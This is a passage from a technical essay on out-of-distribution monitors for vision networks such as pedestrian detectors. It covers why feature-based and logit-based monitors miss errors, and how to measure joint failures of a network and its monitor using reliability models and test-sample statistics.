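Li, Lu and colleagues make the broadest criticism of these monitors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argue that a feature-based monitor measures whether the features are unusual and a logit-based monitor measures whether the network is unsure which class to choose, and that neither is the same as whether the input came from a different distribution.

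To find out how much the features could reveal at best, the researchers tested two ResNets (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained to classify images on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which holds objects outside those classes, Textures, which holds close-ups of surfaces, and iNaturalist, which holds nature photographs. For each pairing of network and OOD dataset, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate ImageNet-1k images from OOD images using the network's last features and the correct labels. They then tested it on images it had not seen. A monitor on the road can't be trained this way for everything it might meet, because nobody has labelled examples of every kind of unexpected input.

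Even the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly on the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining error (1 minus the oracle's AUROC) to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible.

Li and colleagues then looked at the gap between the oracle and an ordinary Mahalanobis monitor. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the normal and OOD features together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the monitor's AUROC by over 10 points on average, because the discarded directions had been adding noise to the distance. They call this part of the error "irrelevant features".

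In a hypothetical example, the monitor scores 0.75 on all features and 0.86 on the best directions, and the oracle scores 0.92. The total error is then 25 points, of which 8 are due to indistinguishable features (1 − 0.92), 11 to irrelevant features (0.86 − 0.75), and 6 to other shortcomings of the distance (0.92 − 0.86).

The feature directions that work best on one test don't necessarily work on another. On ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images. A team that tunes its monitor on photos of fallen branches could therefore make it worse at detecting a mattress on the road.

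Their plainest example is a ResNet-18 trained only on small photographs of planes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The features it produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because telling a cat from a truck doesn't require features that also tell a cat from a dog. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

The overlap also affects monitors that use the logits, because the network computes the logits from the same features. These monitors also fail to distinguish uncertainty about which label is correct from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar image. Many ImageNet photographs are ordinary but show several objects, so more than one label is plausible. Logit-based monitors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the network labeled a class of striped textures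 so confidently that all the logit scores performed near chance.

### What a linear oracle leaves open

Li and colleagues conclude that no feature-based method can correctly detect OOD inputs whose features are indistinguishable from normal ones. This is true if the features are identical, by the equal-features argument. But they tested a linear oracle on the last features, which shows only that one simple kind of classifier, using one layer, could not separate the groups.

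Suppose a single feature equals −2 or +2 equally often on normal images and 0 on OOD images. A linear classifier can only rank images by increasing or decreasing feature value, so its AUROC is 0.5. A monitor that uses the absolute value separates the two groups perfectly. The dog result is even weaker evidence about what information the features contain, because 0.537 is the score of a distance-based monitor, not an oracle, and the overlap is shown only in a two-dimensional plot.

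Earlier layers may also retain information that the last layer has discarded. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on the inner layers of networks and tested them on shifted data. Across six datasets, the best inner layer generally did better than the last. That experiment measured classification rather than alarms, but results for alarms point the same way. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an oracle that picked the best hidden layer of a ResNet-18 clearly improved detection, especially for changes in appearance such as noise or style. The best layer differed between shifts, and some of the most useful layers gave inverted scores.

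Combining layers seems safer than picking one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found small and inconsistent gains from any single inner layer, but steady gains from several together in CLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that adding inner layers improved its own method on every dataset tested and also improved nearest neighbours, but sometimes made a variant of the Mahalanobis distance worse.

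In another respect the oracle's score is too optimistic, because the oracle is trained on the shift it has to find. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, found that across 19 settings a linear classifier with labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels came close to closing the gap. Most of this work used 77 numbers that describe how the features change when parts of the network are switched off, so it is not a direct repeat of Li and colleagues' test. A good oracle score shows that the evidence exists, but finding it without knowing what to look for is much harder.

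### Running the test on a pedestrian detector

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) treats feature collapse as a hazard and asks developers to test for it on chosen features. The oracle, which uses a small classifier called a probe that takes the features as input, is a practical way to do this. Here the two groups should be pedestrians the network missed and pedestrians it detected, since the monitor has to catch the network's errors.

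1. Choose one kind of error, for example people in dark clothing at night. Mixing ten kinds hides the one the features cannot show.
2. Collect labelled frames that neither the detector nor the monitor has trained on. For each missed person, cut out the feature cells that cover her, and cut out cells of similar background from other frames.
3. Match the two groups for lighting, distance and type of road. If every missed person stood in the dark and every background patch came from daylight, the probe would only learn to recognise darkness.
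4. Divide the material into training and test parts by drive. Neighbouring video frames are almost copies of each other, and a probe that has trained on one will recognise the next.
5. Train a linear probe and a small nonlinear one on each layer the monitor could read. Repeat this with the summary the monitor really uses, such as channel averages.
6. Train a small separate network on the image patches themselves, at the size the detector receives. This shows whether the picture held any evidence to begin with.
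7. Score the existing monitor on the same frames.

With 100 examples in each group, an AUROC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of about ±0.07, so a small difference between layers is not meaningful.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every probe is near 0.5, but the network on image patches does well | The backbone has dropped the evidence | Retrain the backbone or add a separate monitor |
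| The network on image patches is near 0.5 as well | The camera or the shrinking step lost the person | Higher resolution or another sensor |
| Probes do well on early layers and badly on later ones | Later layers drop the evidence | Let the monitor read earlier layers |
| Probes do well on the cells and badly on the summary | The monitor's summary loses the person | A finer summary |
| Probes do well on the summary, but the monitor does badly | The score ignores the useful directions | Train an error predictor on labelled errors |

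Even a very good probe may not make a good monitor, because the probe is given the locations to check, while the monitor has to check every cell. YOLOv8's three grids have 8,400 cells in total, so a probe that wrongly fires on one background cell in 1,000 would produce about eight false alarms per image.

Training the probe on one kind of error and testing it on another shows how well a result generalizes. If a probe trained on errors involving people in dark coats also detects errors involving wheelchair users, it has learned something that isn't specific to coats.

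Teams that use OOD images in place of errors should check that the images are new to the network. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents with memos as the OOD class and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's store of normal examples also contained them, so they were not OOD. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A near-perfect probe combined with a detector AUROC below about 0.65 is a warning sign of this mistake. In a controlled trial on image classifiers, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean set-ups.

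### Larger and pretrained backbones

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a richer backbone keeps more evidence. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found that detection from frozen features improved with the quality of the representation in both language and vision models. Detectors that look at nearby examples and detectors that model the whole distribution ended up performing about equally well.

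Li and colleagues found a change in the same direction. With the maximum softmax probability at the FPR95 setting, ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of the ImageNet-OOD images, and the largest DINOv2 model accepted 56.2%. DINOv2 is the successor to the image model DINO and was trained on far more images. But the oracle's error on the largest DINOv2 model was still over 5%, and it fell very slowly as model size increased.

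Part of the gain may come from familiarity, because some large models had seen the supposedly unknown classes during pretraining. Li and colleagues observed a sudden jump in AUROC for them with hardly any change in accuracy.

A car maker would also fine-tune the backbone on its own driving data, which can undo the benefit. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on single-domain images, the number of feature directions in use fell during training and the FPR95 tended to rise. Frozen DINOv2 accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images showing a new class within the familiar domain. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such gaps. Detection is certain to fail if what a model learns without labels is independent of the labels that define "normal". A missed pedestrian on an ordinary street seems closer to the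 harder new-class case, because the domain has not changed.

Yang and colleagues propose using DINOv2 only during training, as a teacher. The network also learns to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that does not help to separate the classes. With ResNet-50, this lowered the FPR95 by 11 to 13 points for three distance-based scores without reducing classification accuracy. The method looks attractive for a small onboard computer, though it would need separate testing on a detector.

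### Training that preserves distances

Around 2020 and 2021, researchers tried to prevent collapse by constraining the network itself. The backbone should keep different inputs apart without exaggerating small changes:

*K*_L · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ ‖Φ(*x*₁) − Φ(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K*_U · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂)

Here *d* is a distance between inputs. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) notes that if *K*_L is above zero, two different inputs can never have the same features. In that case, the equal-features argument no longer applies.

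*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes two ways to keep changes in a network's features in proportion to changes in its input. A gradient penalty increases the training loss when the features react too much or too little to a change in the input. Spectral normalisation takes less computation. It limits how much each layer's weights can stretch distances, and it works for residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it.

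*Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the resulting bound. If each block's correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, then after *n* blocks the distance between two inputs is at least (1 − α)ⁿ and at most (1 + α)ⁿ times the original. With 16 blocks and α = 0.5, the limits are 0.000015 and 657, so the guarantee holds but is useless. With α = 0.1, the limits are 0.19 and 4.6, which is useful, but each block can then change its input very little.

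*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation, a rescaling step in most ResNets, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, which breaks the upper limit unless developers constrain those layers too. Layers that shrink the grid break the lower limit because they discard values.

The distance *d* is the biggest problem for a pedestrian monitor. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* warns that a suitable *d* is difficult to choose for complex data. Suppose *d* is the ordinary distance between pixel values in a grey image of 640 by 640 pixels. A pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels and differs from the wall behind her by 10 grey levels changes the image by a distance of 316. Brightening the whole image by one grey level changes it by 640. A network that preserved this distance perfectly would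 move its features about twice as far for the brightening as for the pedestrian.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) later found that the constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Making the network reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping features that the task doesn't need could even hurt performance. A digit classifier whose design forced it to encode colour did worse on OOD versions of coloured digits.

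Researchers also disagree on whether tight clusters of features are good for detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that tight clusters help detection but make the network generalise worse to new data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training term that pulls each class together made detection worse. Both findings can be true. Tight clusters leave empty space around them, which helps if unfamiliar inputs land there, but training the network to form them can also remove the feature directions that would have distinguished those inputs.

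### Showing the network outliers

Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training data and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. This teaches the backbone at least some features that distinguish outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Detection improved for most new kinds of object, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training.

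In another experiment, the network had an extra class for "other". It learned keyboards and porcupines as normal classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the normal classes. New hazards on the road can be of any kind, so a collection of outliers will always resemble some of them more than others.

But outlier exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the known classes under changed conditions, such as noise and blur. For the pedestrian detector, that could mean missing more people in rain in return for better alarms about unfamiliar objects. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often each occurs, so the team should measure both before adopting outlier exposure.

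### Do better networks make better monitors?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that the more accurately a classifier labelled known classes, the better its confidence tended to reveal unknown ones. The correlation was 0.95 on small benchmarks. On ImageNet it was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within the ResNet family it was almost perfect. They attributed the correlation to calibration, since a better-trained network should be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. With longer training, stronger image augmentation and similar measures, a plain logit score matched or beat much more elaborate methods, which seemed to make special remedies unnecessary.

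Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) later tested 20 detection methods in *A noisy elephant in the room* and found that the correlation varied widely between them. It was strongest for the maximum softmax probability. They explain that this score separates correctly classified images from OOD images well, but is no better than chance (a median AUROC of about 0.5) at separating the network's mistakes on normal images from OOD images. Only four methods reached a median of 0.6 on this second comparison.

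The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified images, weighted by the share of each in the test. If these are 0.95 and 0.5, a classifier with 70% accuracy gets 0.815 overall and one with 95% accuracy gets 0.928. The second score is higher only because the classifier makes fewer mistakes, and the monitor is no better at separating either group from unfamiliar input.

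That confusion is less damaging for an error monitor than it sounds, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues doubt that misclassified normal images should count as false alarms. But the result is weak evidence that a more accurate network will detect more novel inputs.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest controlled test so far. It compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using 21 detection methods and eight OOD sets. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.19%, more accurate networks detected OOD images better (rank correlation 0.38). Above that accuracy, the relation was slightly negative (−0.08). Modern recipes that blend training images squeeze the features and logits into a narrower range, which increases the overlap with OOD images. Performance fell more for methods that use only the network's output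 than for methods based on the geometry of its features. A training recipe that makes the perception network more accurate may therefore still weaken a monitor that shares its backbone.

### When the network learned from wrong labels

Label errors affect the monitor through the network's weights, even if the monitor itself uses no labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained 396 classifiers on clean and mislabeled versions of the same datasets, using both human and artificial label errors, and tested them on seven OOD sets. With 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the median AUROC fell by over 5%.

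The table gives each score's best AUROC across the networks tested. Clothing1M is a set of clothing photos from shopping sites.

| Score | CIFAR-10, clean labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean labels | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.660 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.910 |
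| Nearest neighbours | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.853 | 0.855 |

Detection from the logits got worse on both datasets. Detection from distances between features got worse on CIFAR-10 but held up on Clothing1M, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend these distances because they depend less on the network's prediction. One cause of the decline is that a network trained on randomly wrong labels becomes less confident about every image, so ordinary images start to resemble unfamiliar ones. Artificial errors spread evenly over all images did the most harm, and real annotators' mistakes did less. Fitting the monitor's averages on a smaller, clean set instead of the training images helped little, and it made the Mahalanobis distance perform worse.

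These were classifiers trained on wrong class names. In pedestrian detection, a common label error is a missing box, as with the people behind parked vans. Training on such labels may make these people's features more like those of an empty pavement. That would create the pair of images that the equal-features argument began with. The probe can reveal this only if someone first corrects the labels on the test frames.

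## Measuring how often both fail on the same input

A probe tests whether the features hold evidence of an error, but it doesn't measure how often the finished monitor misses the network's errors. To measure that, the builder has to run the monitor and the network on the same labelled inputs and count the errors the monitor misses.

### Which kind of independence to ask for

A monitor should be "independent" of the network in the sense that the causes of its misses are unrelated to the causes of the network's errors. Its alarms should still be closely related to those errors. Some people take "independent" to mean that the alarms should be statistically unrelated to the errors, but such a monitor is not useful. For example, if a network errs on 500 of 10,000 ordinary images and a monitor raises alarms on 1,000 images picked at random, the monitor catches only about 50 of the 500 errors.

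To measure how often both fail on the same input, a team needs inputs on which the monitor can fail whether or not the network does. Ordinary images are unsuitable because the monitor should raise an alarm on them only if the network is wrong. Suppose the team instead uses 10,000 images of people near the road in fog so thick that the car should slow down regardless of the network's output. The monitor should raise an alarm on every one of these images. In this example, the network is wrong on 2,000 of them and the monitor fails to raise an alarm on 2,000.

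| | Monitor misses | Monitor raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Network right | 1,100 | 6,900 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

If the failures were unrelated, the monitor would miss 20% of the 2,000 images on which the network is wrong, which makes 400 joint failures. There are 900. The miss rate is 45% where the network is wrong and 13.75% where it is right. The correlation between the two kinds of failure is

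(0.09 − 0.2 × 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.16 = 0.31

The correlation between the two failures would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they always happened together. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would put joint failures at 4% of images, less than half the true 9%. The monitor still catches 55% of the perception network's errors, so it is useful.

The correlation is a poor summary on its own. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the probability of a shared failure probably varies with the input. The conditional miss rate is easier to interpret, and reporting the whole table is better still.

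### Counting

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed systems in which one component does the work and another checks it. They point out that one cannot define the checker's coverage without specifying what it checks, so the procedure starts with the perception network.

1. Fix the network version, including its preprocessing, confidence threshold and overlap filter.
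2. Choose test drives on which neither the network nor the monitor has trained, and have people label every pedestrian. The labellers should not start from the network's own boxes, because they could easily overlook the same people.
3. Run the network and mark its errors by a rule written down beforehand, such as how near a person must be and how much of her a box must cover.
4. Set the alarm threshold on other drives, for example at the level that gives a tolerable number of false alarms, and then leave it alone.
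5. Run the monitor on the test drives and fill in the four cells. On ordinary drives, an alarm in the "network right" row is a false alarm, and silence there is correct.
6. Split the table by conditions chosen before anyone has seen the result, such as night, fog, and small or half-hidden pedestrians.

Each encounter with one person should count once, however many frames it lasts. An alarm that comes too late for the car to stop should count as a miss. For example, a car at 50 kilometres per hour that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop, so an alarm when the pedestrian is 10 metres away is too late.

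Each new version of the network needs a new count of joint failures, even if it makes fewer errors. Suppose retraining cuts the errors in the fog example from 2,000 to 1,500, but the monitor now misses 1,000 of them instead of 900. The car has become more dangerous even though the network has improved. Popov and Strigini describe how a fix can cause this by removing errors that the checking component used to catch and introducing others that it misses.

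### Splitting the table by condition

Suppose 8,000 of the fog images come from daytime and 2,000 from night.

| Condition | Images | Network wrong | Monitor misses | Joint failures | Joint failures if unrelated | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 800 | 800 | 120 | 80 | 15% |
| Night | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 780 | 720 | 65% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 400 | 45% |

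Within each condition, the number of joint failures is fairly close to what independent failures would produce. If the network and the monitor failed independently within each condition, there would still be 800 joint failures in total. So 400 of the 500 extra joint failures arise because both fail more often at night.

Overall coverage is the average of the coverage in each condition, weighted by that condition's share of network errors. Coverage is 85% by day and 35% at night, and 40% of the errors occur by day and 60% at night, so overall coverage is 55%. Weighting by the number of images instead gives 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35% = 75%. Popov and Strigini identified this mistake in general form and showed that it can make the estimate too high or too low. Joint failures per image, in contrast, can be averaged by the number of images.

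This also lets a team reuse its counts for a different mix of conditions. If only 2% of the foggy images in real driving were taken at night, the joint failure rate would be 0.98 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 39% = 2.25%, and the network's error rate would be 11%. The conditional miss rate would be about 20% instead of 45%, with the same network and monitor.

The reweighting works only if the test images within each condition resemble the real ones. Popov and Strigini warn against trusting coverage measured with injected faults, because a different mix of faults or inputs could in principle move it anywhere between 0 and 1. They consider extremes unlikely, but say that reports of such experiments usually give no argument for how large the error might be. Adding artificial fog to clear images has the same weakness. Extra drives on real foggy nights are a safer way to collect more errors, as long as the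 team corrects for night being overrepresented in the data.

### Why separate programs fail together

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee explained why the programs would fail on the same inputs even if the teams never spoke to each other.

The difficulty of input *x*, θ(*x*), is the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on *x*.

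1. Fix an input *x*. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on it with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)².
2. The next input *X* is random, so the probability that both fail is the average E[θ(*X*)²].
3. By definition, the variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The product of the two failure rates is E[θ]². The variance of θ is never negative, so for two programs written in the same way, the average probability that both fail can't be lower than this product. It equals the product only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

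If one program fails on an input, that suggests the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. Every program handles the most common input, which makes up 99% of use. On each of the other four, a random program fails with probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Its overall probability of failure is 0.0058, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0000336. The true probability that both fail is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the other also fails in 64% of cases.

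In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million cases and found that simultaneous failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Yet Littlewood and colleagues note that groups of three versions with majority voting were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. Dependent failures reduce the benefit of a second component but don't necessarily remove it.

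Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B. An input can then have two difficulties, θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*), and the same steps give

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case both fail together less often than the product of their individual failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues regard a negative covariance as possible but see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

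### The extra term for a shared backbone

The model also applies to perception if a training recipe replaces the programming team. A network's weights depend partly on chance, through the random starting weights and the order of the training images. Let θ_N(*x*) be the share of networks from one recipe that are wrong on *x*, and θ_M(*x*) the share of monitors that miss on it. If the team trains the monitor separately, the two fail independently for any fixed *x*, and the formula with the covariance applies. In the fog example, if all images within a condition are equally difficult, θ_N and θ_M are both 0.1 by day and 0.6 at night. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.04.

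A shared-backbone monitor breaks the step in which the two fail independently on a given input. One random draw of the backbone's weights now affects both, so a further term appears:

P(both fail) = E[θ_N] × E[θ_M] + Cov(θ_N, θ_M) + E[*c*(*X*)]

Here *c*(*x*) is the covariance, across training runs, between "the network is wrong on *x*" and "the monitor misses *x*". In the example, 0.09 splits into 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01.

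The last term can be positive or negative. Suppose half of all training runs produce a backbone that fails to separate a dark coat from the wall behind it. In those runs the network misses the woman and the monitor raises no alarm, while in the other runs both work, so sharing makes *c*(*x*) positive. The case for reusing the network depends on *c*(*x*) being negative, which can happen if the monitor reads the logits. Such a monitor may detect that this particular network is uncertain about this particular image, which a separate monitor could not do. It is then less likely to miss in the runs where the network is wrong.

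The remaining 0.01 in the example does not necessarily come from shared weights. Images within "night" also differ in difficulty, because some people are farther away or wear darker clothes, and splitting the images into only two conditions hides these differences.

A team can separate the two explanations by training, say, five networks with different starting weights and building a monitor on each. It then measures how often each network fails on the same images as its own monitor (5 own pairs) and as the other networks' monitors (20 crossed pairs). All pairs are tested on the same images, so input difficulty affects them equally, but only the own pairs share weights. If joint failures average 9.0% of images for the own pairs and 8.4% for the crossed pairs, shared weights account for 0.6 percentage points. Input difficulty accounts for the other 4.4 points above the 4% given by multiplying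 the two failure rates. In that case, moving the monitor to a backbone trained by the same recipe on the same images would hardly help.

Five training runs take a lot of compute, and the result describes the recipe's average. The two-by-two table is the relevant measurement for the pair that goes into the car. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formula holds for a specific pair when each difficulty is replaced by a function that is 1 where that component fails and 0 elsewhere. The fog table gives 0.09 = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.05 directly, with no assumption about other networks.

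### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The table counts every network error alike, although a missed person on a distant pavement is in less danger than one in front of the bumper. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three quantities that allow for this. They start from two scores for what happens after the network processes an input. The safety return *R*_S adds up how safe the following moments are, and the mission return *R*_M adds up how much progress the vehicle makes. Averaged over all inputs:

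- safety gain = *R*_S(network with monitor) − *R*_S(network alone)
- residual hazard = *R*_S(perfect network) − *R*_S(network with monitor)
- availability cost = *R*_M(network alone) − *R*_M(network with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor.

In the simplest scoring, an input gets a safety return of 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor misses the error, and 1 otherwise. Its mission return is 0 if the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the car has 1,000 encounters with pedestrians on ordinary drives and the network misses the person in 50. The monitor raises an alarm in 30 of those 50 and in 38 of the other 950. The average safety return is 0.950 for the network alone, 0.980 with the monitor, and 1 for a perfect network, so the safety gain is 0.030 and the residual hazard is 0.020. The 38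 false alarms lower the average mission return from 1 to 0.962, so the availability cost is 0.038. Dividing the safety gain and the residual hazard by the network's error rate of 0.05 gives a coverage of 60% and a conditional miss rate of 40%. Dividing the availability cost by 0.95, the fraction of encounters the network gets right, gives a false-alarm rate of 4%.

Suppose 10 of the 50 missed people were in the car's path and 40 were on the pavement, and that missing someone on the pavement counts a tenth as much as missing someone in the path. The monitor caught 2 of the 10 and 28 of the 40. The safety gain becomes (2 + 2.8)/1,000 = 0.0048 and the residual hazard (8 + 1.2)/1,000 = 0.0092. The monitor catches 60% of the errors but removes only 34% of the hazard. The factor of a tenth is a judgement that the team has to defend.

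Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, with the car making an emergency stop whenever the monitor raised an alarm. They repeated the scene 53 times with different image faults. Scored frame by frame, the safety gain was 0.187 and the residual hazard 0.060, so the monitor caught about three quarters of the frames with detection errors, at an availability cost of 0.065. Scored by accidents, it prevented only half of the collisions, which occurred in 15% of the runs (about four of eight), and the availability cost was 0.80. That availability figure depends heavily on a rule of the simulation that a car never set off again after braking, so one early false alarm stopped it for the rest of the run. A real car would drive on, but the frame-level scores did not reveal the problem.

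These definitions also cover false alarms that reduce safety. In another of their cases, a drone has to pick an emergency landing site, and rejecting a good site can leave it with nothing better, so the safety gain can be negative.

### Why a high AUROC does not replace the count

Suppose a monitor ranks 900 of 1,000 foggy images above every image in a large clear set and scatters the other 100 at random among the clear ones. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. At the threshold that accepts 95% of clear images, it misses about 95 of the 1,000 foggy images, so its FPR95 is 9.5%.

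If the network errs on 100 foggy images unrelated to the monitor's weak spots, the monitor misses about 9 or 10 of those errors. If the network errs on exactly the 100 images that the monitor cannot tell from clear ones, the monitor misses about 95. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases because it is calculated without the network's errors. The second case is extreme, but a shared backbone makes such overlap more likely, since a foggy image whose features look like those of an empty clear road may cause both the network and the monitor to fail.

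An OOD benchmark also misses joint failures on familiar images, because it counts the monitor's silence as a success even when the network misclassifies the image. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores every alarm twice. An alarm on a familiar image that the network has misclassified counts as a false alarm for OOD detection and as a success for avoiding network errors.

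The choice of score can also change which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues, who argued for judging monitors by network errors, compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset. One of them, which encloses the training features in boxes, clearly caught the largest share of network errors but had no such lead at catching OOD images, so a builder choosing from the OOD results would have had no reason to pick it.

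An AUROC that compares missed pedestrians with detected ones is more informative, but it still averages over thresholds that the car will never use. The team therefore needs the table at the threshold it has fixed.

### How many errors the test needs

A monitor that has caught all *n* observed network errors may still have a conditional miss rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the conditional miss rate is at most about 3/*n*. That bound is about 1% for 300 errors and 10% for 30.

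Each miss raises the bound. The numerator is about 4.7 with one miss and 6.3 with two, instead of 3 with none. Higher confidence also requires more trials. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure.

The number *n* counts network errors, which are rare in a good network. In the earlier example, the car's network failed to detect a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000, and the monitor missed one in 100 of those failures. To support that one-in-100 rate, a team needs 300 independent errors without a miss, which takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the joint failure rate of one in 100,000 directly also takes about 300,000 encounters, because encounters in which the network succeeds provide no information about misses.

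Splitting the errors by condition quickly leaves few in each group. Day or night, clear or foggy, near or far, and fully visible or half hidden make 16 combinations. If 200 errors spread evenly over them, each has 12 or 13, and even a monitor that catches all 12 could still have a miss rate of up to about 25%. A team may have to choose the two or three conditions that matter most and deliberately collect errors for those.

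Video makes the sample look larger than it is. Eckhardt and Lee assume that successive inputs are independent. Littlewood and colleagues find this reasonable for a reactor's shutdown system, which is likely to go months between the times it must act. A camera that takes 10 frames per second records a pedestrian 30 times in three seconds, with nearly the same clothing, background and light each time. If the monitor catches the perception network's error in the first frame, it will probably catch it in most of the others.

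A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same encounter. If ρ = 0.9, 300 frames from 10 encounters of 30 frames each count as about 11 independent errors. Treating the frames as independent would give a bound of 1% instead of about 27%.

Encounters aren't fully independent either. Ten people the network missed on one foggy night were all filmed in the same fog by the same camera, perhaps on the same badly lit street. Testing over many drives, places and evenings helps more than filming longer on one drive. A cautious team can count each drive as a single trial in the 3/*n* rule, which gives a much weaker bound.

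Finally, if the team finds two misses, retrains the monitor until it catches them and tests on the same drives again, a clean result is no longer evidence of a low miss rate. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free trials since the repair. For the monitor, this means testing on new drives and restarting *n* at zero.

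## What published tests of shared and separate monitors show

A brief search found no published study that fairly compares shared and separate monitors. A fair comparison would give one perception network two monitors of the same size, trained on the same images and labels, with one reading the network's features and the other reading features from a different source. It would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and count how often each one fails on the same inputs as the network. The existing studies change several things at once, usually the source of the features, the training method and the alarm rate.

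The closest is the runway study by Dario and colleagues. It counts every error equally, so its residual hazard is the joint failure rate.

### Errors on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic landing images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A box was correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. The detector erred on 20.2% of the test images, or about 447.

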